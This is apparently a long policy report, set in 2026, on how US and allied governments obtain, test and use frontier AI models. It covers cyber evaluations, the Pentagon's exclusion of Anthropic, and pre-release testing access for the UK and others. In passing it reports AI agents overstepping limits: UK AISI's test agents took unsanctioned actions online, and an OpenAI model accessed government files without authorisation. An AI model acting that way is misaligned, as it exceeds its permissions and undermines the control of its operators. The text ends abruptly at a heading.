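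The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 was much faster. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, before Moonshot's planned deadline for publishing the weights. But the testers could run only some of their evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their overall estimate of its cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

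Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, while the two best US models finished it six and seven times. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for one against seven and 0.06 for one against six, so even ten attempts are nearly enough to rank Kimi K3 below both models. Other results also put Kimi K3 behind. None of its 41 ExploitBench attempts reached arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The strongest US models reached it in an average of 20 of 41 attempts.

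*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, by contrast, beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's own announcement. The government test covered only cyberattacks, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other, but someone who used Moonshot's table to judge the danger from hackers would probably have overestimated the model.

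The joint assessment also gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench. About two weeks earlier, CAISI had published a score of 21.4% for the same model on the same benchmark, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The joint assessment does not explain the difference, which is too small to affect the ranking but large enough to suggest that the set-up or scoring had changed.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

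A fair comparison starts with giving every model the same tests. Testers should choose the tests before they see any results, and at least some should be unpublished. The tests also have to be hard enough to show differences between the most capable models, which is why UK AISI is building simulated networks with active defences. Whenever it changes a test, it will need to run the new version on older models, so developers would have to keep those models available.

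A fair comparison requires versions of the models with equivalent safeguards. In its July assessment, CAISI switched off "system-level" safeguards, such as classifiers, on the American models, but left in place the refusals that developers had trained into them. A model trained to refuse more often may then score lower than an equally capable one that refuses less. This would be solved if every developer agreed to supply a helpful-only version. UK AISI, as what it calls a "trusted testing partner", can already disable cyber classifiers, but the trained refusals remain.

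Equal effort is harder to define. CAISI gives every model the same token budget, but token prices differ between companies, so a criminal with $10,000 could buy more tokens from one than from another. Evaluators could report results at several budgets and with two harnesses, a common one and the best one they can build for each model. They would also have to give each model about the same number of expert days, which is difficult when one model arrives a month before release and another a week before. A model may also score lower just because its developer didn't send testers a set-up guide like the one OpenAI gave METR.

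To decide how many attempts to run, testers can first choose the smallest difference that would change a decision. If the difference between 30% and 60% matters, ten attempts are too few. UK AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are already precise, which should make it more practical to run larger numbers of attempts.

Finally, evaluators need to report which checkpoint they tested. CAISI's July assessment gives scores for Mythos Preview without specifying the checkpoint, although UK AISI had by then published results for two. Testers can keep the exact file of an open-weight model and repeat the test years later, but with a closed model they depend on the developer to identify the version, leave it unchanged during the test and tell them when a newer one replaces it. A government can buy more attempts and write better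 tests by itself, but it needs every developer's cooperation to get matching versions and known checkpoints.

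## Do defence, intelligence and civilian agencies get to use every developer's models?

A government department can test a developer's models without being allowed to use them. In early March 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic's products, several Commerce Department offices removed them from their systems. By early May, the department's testing centre had renegotiated its agreement to examine Anthropic's new models.

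To use a model, an agency needs a contract, approval from its security officials and a version that runs on its own network. Different officials control each of these, so access varies across the government. In late 2026, civilian agencies can buy Anthropic's models at a discount, but the Pentagon excludes them.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to supply agencies that do classified work. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, its main family of models, in 2024. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Much of this history comes from the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

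These customers used Claude Gov, a special version of Claude, under a looser usage policy than commercial customers had. The policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or block a forbidden use, so it relied on the contract alone to enforce these limits.

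In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform. The Pentagon asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required a similar clause in every AI contract the department signed.

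On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

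#### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon argues that military decisions belong to the president and the officers under him, and that a supplier with a veto over lawful uses would share in those decisions. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche made this argument in a post that MeriTalk quoted in April. A commander who relies on a model also needs to know in advance that it will work, and Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's reserved control makes this uncertain. According to a written declaration by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, Anthropic proposed in December 2025 that officials call the company in real time when they needed an exception. If that is accurate, it supports the Pentagon's concern, because a call could take too long during an attack.

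Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. It told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so allowing any "lawful" surveillance sets only a weak limit. It worried, too, that Claude could collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two sides could not agree.

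Michael has since described the restrictions more broadly. In a November television interview reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. The court found that only two restrictions were still in dispute, and neither covers all weapons development.

OpenAI, another Pentagon supplier, says its defence contracts also bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic's list is similar, so the disagreement may have been more about who decides whether a particular use is forbidden than about which uses to forbid. Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater"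 in an internal memo that later leaked, which suggests he considered them weaker than Anthropic's.

#### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had relied on two laws that have to be challenged in different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and one of the designations on 26 March, but left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation. It weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

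In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Her evidence included an email that Michael sent Amodei the day after Hegseth signed the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. But on 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two to one.

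The two outcomes can coexist because the laws define risk differently. The law in the California case covers sabotage by an "adversary". The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which applied in the Washington case, covers interference by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The Washington majority therefore did not require bad intent. The dissenting judge thought the Act required it, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

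The courts also interpreted the same incidents differently. By September the government had given up its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory change it through an update. The majority also cited refusals at one agency and an objection that Anthropic had reportedly raised to a military operation. In Lin's account, the refusals happened because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he did not object to the operation. The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, which is a low bar, so its ruling is weak evidence that Claude was dangerous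 to use.

#### Phase-out and position in December

The Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude, longer than planned. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Unnamed sources told the BBC that staff were still using Claude in late September for research, intelligence work and operations against Iran (relayed by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*). In October a Pentagon spokesperson confirmed that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*).

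Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

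Unless the court changes its ruling, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Contractors have to remove Claude only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing, and they may use it for other customers. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the wider ban on dealings with the company. But the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the appeals court's reading could apply to any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

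### What agencies can buy and run

The table shows the known position of the four developers with frontier models in these defence or purchasing arrangements. Maven, which the company Palantir runs, is the Pentagon's main system for sorting intelligence. "No source" means that no source cited in this section covers the point.

| Developer | Classified military systems | Government-wide purchasing |
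|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In use from 2024; 2025 award of up to $200 million; Pentagon reported the end of use in October 2026 | $1 per user until 31 October 2026; a 40% discount on usage under a deal of 27 October |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT on Maven by September 2026; ceiling: no source | Discounted usage prices until 31 December 2028 |
| xAI | Grok on Maven by September 2026; ceiling: no source | No source |
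| Google | Signed an agreement with the Pentagon during the lawsuits; systems and ceiling: no source | Earlier Gemini deal; no successor announced by September 2026 |

Information about classified systems comes mostly from officials' remarks. Michael did not specify which versions of ChatGPT and Grok were on Maven, so an analyst there may be using a much older model than GPT-6 Astra.

The purchasing deals are better documented. The General Services Administration negotiates them for the whole government under a programme called OneGov. In 2025 developers competed for federal users with nominal prices: OpenAI charged $1 per agency and Anthropic $1 per user. FedScoop's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had moved to charging by usage, and Anthropic did the same in October. Under the old prices, an agency could give everyone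 an account for almost nothing. Now its bill will grow with usage, so a small agency may have to ration a model that a large one uses freely.

The October deal with Anthropic covers all three branches of the federal government as well as state, local, tribal and territorial governments, according to Business Today. It includes approved environments for sensitive but unclassified work. Classified work is outside its stated scope. Anthropic says federal civilian agencies' use of Claude grew about twentyfold in a year. Nobody has independently checked that figure, but if it is roughly right, the February ban had little lasting effect outside the Pentagon.

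A purchasing deal also does not cover everything a developer makes. The October discount applies to Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and Anthropic's API. An agency that buys Claude at a discount probably still has to pass Anthropic's vetting to use Mythos 5.1.

### Which agencies had Mythos?

Several parts of the government had reason to want Claude Mythos Preview because it was good at finding software flaws. The best evidence of who got it is Anthropic's sworn statements in the California case, which the government did not rebut. Anthropic said it briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company received the model, and later gave access to "government partners", whom the court did not name in its summary.

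Lin's ruling cites news reports from April that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, and that the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules to let other agencies use it. The BBC's unnamed sources claimed that Pentagon staff used Mythos throughout the dispute. These reports are not official confirmation by the agencies.

If the NSA reports are right, one part of the Defense Department was adopting a new Anthropic model while the rest was under orders to remove the old ones. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk. Michael explained in a May interview that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" and that officials were handling it across the government.

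It is unclear whether the NSA still had Mythos after October. The spokesperson mentioned no exception when saying that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. In November, when an interviewer asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, Michael gave a narrower answer. He said it did not use Claude for war, for supply-chain work or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. His answer does not rule out defensive cyber work, although he may not have intended to leave that possibility open.

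There is even less evidence about CISA, which defends civilian federal networks. The press reports Lin cited about the use of Mythos did not mention CISA. After Trump's February order, its parent department, Homeland Security, told staff to set up firewalls blocking Anthropic's tools for all the department's users, so CISA's staff presumably lost access to ordinary Claude at least until Lin's injunction of 26 March. That block came before Anthropic announced Mythos in April, so it doesn't show whether CISA received the new model later. CISA could also have received it without a public announcement.

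The possible gap matters because Executive Order 14409 relies on CISA to help hospitals, banks and utilities obtain defensive tools. CISA's staff could advise them much better if they had used a model like Mythos. They could also learn from the NSA, but it works largely in secret, and a finding about a flaw in civilian software may take time to reach people without the right clearance.

Evaluation access does not fill this gap. A CISA employee who joined the Commerce Department's tests could learn how well a model attacks a test network, but would still need separate permission to run it on an agency's software.

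### The cost of depending on one supplier

Michael conceded in September that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, even apart from its dispute with Anthropic. The supplier might have fallen behind its competitors, for example, and left troops with an inferior tool. In February Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from. The market did offer many, but the Pentagon had far fewer to choose from in the systems it was already running.

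Maven shows why replacing a model takes time. According to the BBC's sources, analysts used it to review satellite images and drone footage, then passed data to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for commanders. A replacement has to accept the same data and produce results that are at least as reliable. Even a small difference in how a new model summarises an image could mislead an analyst who is used to the old one. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, took the late removal of Claude as evidence that the department cannot simply add and remove such models.

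Contractors had to do similar work. Trade associations told the California court that the ban had frozen partnerships and forced members to re-engineer products for the government. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model so it could continue work on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. There is no public estimate of the total cost. The associations wanted the court to lift the ban, so they had reason to emphasise the disruption.

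#### Why the classified version is often older

According to Lin's ruling, a Claude model on a classified network stays fixed after delivery, so Anthropic has to train a replacement instead of patching it like ordinary software. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test the new model before anyone can use it in operations, comparing its answers to realistic prompts with those of earlier models and of people.

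The Pentagon has not published how long approval takes, but even a fairly quick review would leave classified users behind the public. Suppose that approval takes 90 days and the developer releases a new model every 56 days, the gap between the public release of GPT-5.6 and the first release of Astra. The first model would be approved on day 90, when the second had already been out for 34 days. The third would come out on day 112, but the second would not be approved until day 146. Classified users would therefore always be one or two models behind.

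The delay is sometimes reasonable. An agency may prefer an older model whose mistakes it understands, and security testing is one of the few protections against a model that someone has tampered with. For a task such as sorting reports, last year's model may do nearly as well as a newer one. The delay matters more in cyber defence, where an attacker with a newer model could find flaws that the agency's older model misses.

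#### Several suppliers

With several approved models, the Pentagon could switch when one falls behind, fails or becomes unavailable because of a contract dispute. It could also choose a model to suit the task. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He was defending his own decision to remove Claude and gave no measurements, but different missions plausibly need different models.

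Each additional supplier adds security and engineering work. If four developers each delivered a new model every two months, officials would have to evaluate 24 models a year, compared with six from a single developer. A new company may also need a facility clearance, which took 18 months in Anthropic's case. Engineers have to keep each model connected to the department's data and check that prompts written for one model work with another. They also have to test backup models, because one that has gone untested for a year may not work when the main model fails.

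The department could limit these costs by choosing two models for its most important systems and approving others only for particular jobs. It could also design its software so that one model can be replaced with another, and rehearse the switch. This would take some money and staff time every year, but much less than an unplanned replacement during a war.

More suppliers would not solve every problem. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems would take 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed the government set-up, which has no programming interface to GenAI.mil, no way to build agents and no connection to an inbox. ChatGPT and Grok had recently joined the platform, but another chatbot with the same restrictions would probably save little of that time.

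Having several suppliers also would not make up for the absence of a developer whose model has an unusual ability. In October, 17 former national security officials asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, and cited the Pentagon's continuing interest in Mythos as an example of what the government could lose by excluding Anthropic. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they also expect the designation to discourage other developers from setting safeguards. Being without Mythos is probably less serious now than in April, because OpenAI's Astra also finds and exploits unknown flaws. But the best model for a particular task can change within weeks, and the Pentagon cannot use Anthropic's next model, however good it is, while the exclusion lasts.

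## Do allied governments get the same models at the same time as Washington?

Allied governments sometimes get frontier models before release, as the United States does, but they cannot count on it. Britain, whose access is the best documented, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026 but did not get Claude Mythos 5.1 in the same week. Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies test new models first. In October it reportedly withdrew the request.

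### How Britain got its access

The British government set up UK AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Kyle (2025), the technology secretary who renamed it the AI Security Institute, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its work on risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The institute has always had to ask companies for their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that it has no legal power to compel them to share, and that giving it that power would take legislation.

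Developers cooperated anyway, partly because the institute finds flaws they can fix before launch. Narayan (2025), now AI minister, told Parliament in a written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence* that the institute had tested more than 30 models. Narayan (2026), in another answer with the same title, said the institute had found many vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had dealt with before release. Ministers have an interest in praising their own institute, but the developers' safety documents also list flaws it found.

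In June 2026 Britain and the United States were still testing models alongside each other. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), both governments had helped test Claude Fable 5's safeguards by attacking them in the weeks before its launch.

### The September request and the October reversal

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved US organisations only. It did not send the model to UK AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a letter that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had the model, The Indian Express reported. He also stressed that the institute could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint.

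The limit therefore applied to every foreign organisation, not just the British testers. UK AISI could presumably still use Claude Fable 5.1 as an ordinary customer, but the model's extra safeguards block some of the tasks the institute would most want to test.

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. Kelly linked the request to the models released on 22 September, which were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Prime Minister Andy Burnham met Trump that same day. He was in New York that week to propose that the institute take a leading role in AI safety worldwide.

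The public evidence that the administration reversed its position comes mainly from one newspaper and a British minister. The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded, according to Reuters' summary in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan announced the next day that Britain would be able to test the leading models before release. He credited a recent summit with King Charles for helping ministers and technology executives to talk, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

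Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that Britain regained access after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper stories. The White House could have made its request weeks before Politico learned of it, so the interruption may have been longer.

Access has since resumed at least in part. On 12 October, Narayan said the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, among other models. Google had announced Argon on 30 September, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026), so his statement does not show that British testers had it before anyone else outside the company.

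GPT-6.2 Astra provides better evidence. OpenAI says UK AISI tested a pre-release version of the model, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*, which dates the public release to about mid-November. The institute published its results on 1 December and plans to run the same test on other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It is unclear whether the institute has received Mythos 5.1 since September.

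The table compares British and American access to the main models in this dispute. "No source" means none of the sources cited here covers the point.

| Model | Release in 2026 | UK AISI's access | US government's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Tested the safeguards before release | Tested the safeguards before release |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June to partners, 9 July to the public | Tested before release | Previews from late May |
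| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, US organisations only | None at release; later access unclear | Testers had it by early September |
| GPT-6 Astra | From 3 September | Tested before release | Reviewed before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly held back for US review | No source |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Announced 30 September | Testing by 12 October | No source |
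| GPT-6.2 Astra | About mid-November | Tested a pre-release version | No source |

### Was this the policy for every model?

A senior US official defended the request, telling Politico that US review first was "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). If the official meant that Britain had to wait until after a model's release, the remark is wrong, because UK AISI tested Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Astra before their releases.

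The official may have meant only that US agencies go first and allies can follow before launch. Astra could fit, since UK AISI seems to have tested it shortly before launch and US officials could have finished their review by then, but nobody has published the dates of the US review. Fable 5 fits less well, because Anthropic described both governments' work as happening in the same few weeks and did not mention any order.

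The loss of Mythos 5.1 alarmed British officials, according to a Financial Times story retold in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Their alarm suggests that they were not used to waiting. Bloomberg also called the September request a change of US policy. The official was more likely describing a rule that the White House had recently adopted, or wanted to adopt, than a settled practice.

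The request also does not fully explain why Britain went without Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents the request as the cause, but Politico reported the request more than three weeks after the model's launch, and wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. The Financial Times reported that some Whitehall officials suspected Washington had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, but had no confirmation.

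An earlier, unreported request would explain Anthropic's announcement, which promised to coordinate with the US government on access for foreign partners. But it would not explain why OpenAI could let UK AISI test Astra, which is also very good at cyberattacks and came out two days later. The White House may have approached OpenAI after the British tests had begun, or may have asked only Anthropic at first. Anthropic could also have acted without being asked, since the government had forced it to withdraw two models in June over foreign access. Anthropic gave UK AISI no explanation, according to Bloomberg.

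### The June ban on foreign nationals

Several reports on the September dispute mention that the US government had earlier blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. That block was the order that took Fable 5 offline in June, not a separate restriction.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June,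 and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

The letter cited two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The firm found no precedent for using such grounds against every foreign person regardless of country.

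Lawyers also question whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the regulations, someone who releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has made a "deemed export". But a customer who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the weights or the source code. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the department's export bureau said that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

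The government could reply that a foreign company might copy some of Fable 5's abilities by training its own model on a large number of Fable 5's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply weak. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of copying a model's abilities would make sharing its answers one.

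Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question in that case.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, defended the order by saying it resulted from an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global. He noted that such letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The State Department would normally raise the effect on allies, so the Commerce Department could cut them off without a formal diplomatic objection reaching Lutnick.

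The order made no known exception for allied governments. UK AISI had helped test Fable 5 before its launch, but three days after the launch it would have needed a licence to use the model. The exemption of 26 June covered the trusted partners' foreign employees, and Anthropic described the organisations it then reconnected as American. For a few days, British employees of those organisations could apparently use Mythos 5 while UK AISI could not.

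US organisations also got Mythos 5 back first. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for its international partners. UK AISI had the model again by 25 July, when it began the test runs in which agents took unsanctioned actions. Britain had to wait again when Mythos 5.1 came out, although no export control was in force.

Anthropic's commitments when the department lifted the controls included finding and fixing security risks, helping to develop standards for future models and reporting malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic also promised "designated government partners" expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. It made that promise in a section on working with the US government and made no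 matching promise to allies. Washington therefore gained a firmer claim to see models first, without having to prove in court that the June order was lawful.

### The European Commission's legal powers

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a legal power to evaluate AI models, which UK AISI lacks. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents are not enough to check compliance with the law, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole union. It can request access through the model's API or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

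This power makes refusal expensive, but it probably does not give European officials access to models as early as American officials get it. The Commission has to give a legal basis and reasons for each request, so Article 92 is better suited to investigating a particular model than to seeing every new one before launch. The rules apply to models that a developer places on the European market, so a model offered only to US organisations may fall outside them. If Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 in Europe, however, the Commission could argue that the model on the market is the underlying set of weights, which Mythos 5.1 shares, and that the rules therefore cover Mythos 5.1 too. Anthropic could reply that Mythos 5.1 is a separate product that it has never offered there.

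The threat of a European fine also doesn't override a US order. If the Commission had requested Fable 5 in mid-June under these powers, Anthropic would have needed a US licence to comply. It could have faced penalties in Europe for refusing, or in the United States for complying without one. The Commission objected to the June order at the time. According to the Financial Times story, it called security a shared problem and warned against measures that discriminate between partners.

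Britain's institute, by contrast, has worked with developers for years and often gets models before release, but it has no legal remedy if a company stops sending them. A British law could create a remedy for models sold in Britain, but an American export order would pose the same problem.

### Japan, Canada, Australia and India

UK AISI has counterparts in ten other countries, including France and Japan, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Having a testing body does not guarantee a government access to the strongest models. Since no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 in early September, the Japanese, Canadian, Australian and Indian governments cannot have had it. The June order also treated them the same as every other country.

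These governments differ from Britain mainly in that it is unclear whether the October reversal applies to them. Reuters described it as permission for American developers to share models with the British institute and did not mention other countries, so a Japanese or Australian official cannot tell from the report whether OpenAI may send them a model early. It is also unclear whether any of the four governments has since received Mythos 5.1.

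Australia and Canada have recent reasons to want earlier access. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. The Jakarta Post reported in December that the Canadian government had recently been among the targets of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Earlier testing would have given officials some idea of what such models could do to their systems, though it might not have prevented either incident.

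Commercial access is growing in India. Anthropic has announced a partnership to supply Claude to 50,000 employees of the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services across 56 countries. A government that relied on commercial access would get each model on launch day with its safeguards on, like any other customer. Officials could use the model for ordinary work and to check the safeguards, but they would get no advance warning, and the June order showed that such access can disappear in an evening.

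### Why Washington might test first

The administration's stated reason for going first is to secure US systems before developers share a new model with partners. Early access gives US defenders a head start, and each additional recipient makes it more likely that someone will leak a finding or lose control of an account. The risk is greater for testers because they often use versions with reduced safeguards. In July, UK AISI's agents took unsanctioned actions on the internet, which shows that even a capable institute can lose control of a model during a test.

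Foreign testing bodies may also share what they learn with their intelligence services. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, issued advice based on UK AISI's latest results. This is how a government should use such findings, and few American officials would worry about Britain having them. But if the United States lets one ally test early, others will ask to do the same, and some will have weaker security or more distant relations with Washington.

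A short delay might do allies little harm. If US agencies needed only a week with a model that was a month from release, UK AISI could still have three weeks with it.

The security argument is more convincing for wide operational use than for testing by a trusted ally. Testers can work on the developer's servers without receiving the weights, so they need not take away anything that could spread. A group of US organisations also got Mythos 5.1 before UK AISI, the British government's testers, and each of those organisations posed the same risk of leaks. If the aim was to contain the model's capabilities while the government secured its systems, it is not obvious why a company's security team posed less risk than UK AISI.

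### What the delay costs

Allied governments run much of the same software as American ones, so a flaw that a model finds in Chrome is as dangerous in London as in Washington. A head start for US agencies can also create a new risk for allies. When a company publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not yet installed the update. An ally that first hears of the flaw that day has to install the update before attackers can exploit it, while US agencies that helped find the flaw can prepare in advance.

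Allies also have limited time to prepare before attackers can download models with similar abilities. The AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A 30-day wait would therefore use up between a seventh and a quarter of that time.

Making UK AISI wait until after release to test models would also hurt the United States. The institute has more money and staff than its American counterpart. Other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, use its testing software, Inspect. When the institute reports a flaw before launch and the developer fixes it, American users benefit. If it can't test until after release, the public uses the flawed version in the meantime.

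Testing in sequence also takes longer. Suppose US agencies use the full 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows, and British testers then take the 20 business days (28 calendar days) that the European code of practice considers appropriate. The two reviews would take 58 days, slightly longer than the 56-day gap between GPT-5.6 and Astra, so Britain would still have been testing one model when the next came out. If both governments began together, they would finish within 30 days and could compare results while the developer still had time to act. They might duplicate some work either way, but they can divide it up only if both have the model at the same time.

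The damage to trust is harder to measure, though there are signs of it. By August the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of what would happen if Britain lost access to the newest models, according to the Financial Times. Even after the reversal, Narayan told Bloomberg, which had asked how long the arrangement would last, that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He also planned to argue that Britain should develop more of the technology itself, LBC reported. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to depend less on early access, do more to build up Britain's AI testing industry, and do more research on ways to verify and trace what AI systems do. It could do that research even if Washington asked developers to stop sending it models.

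## What does unequal or delayed access do to national security?

There is no publicly known case of an attack succeeding because a government received a model late. Evidence supports some of the steps that could lead to such harm, but the others rest on argument alone. Early access is also much less useful if nobody can fix the flaws that a model finds.

### How a gap could do harm

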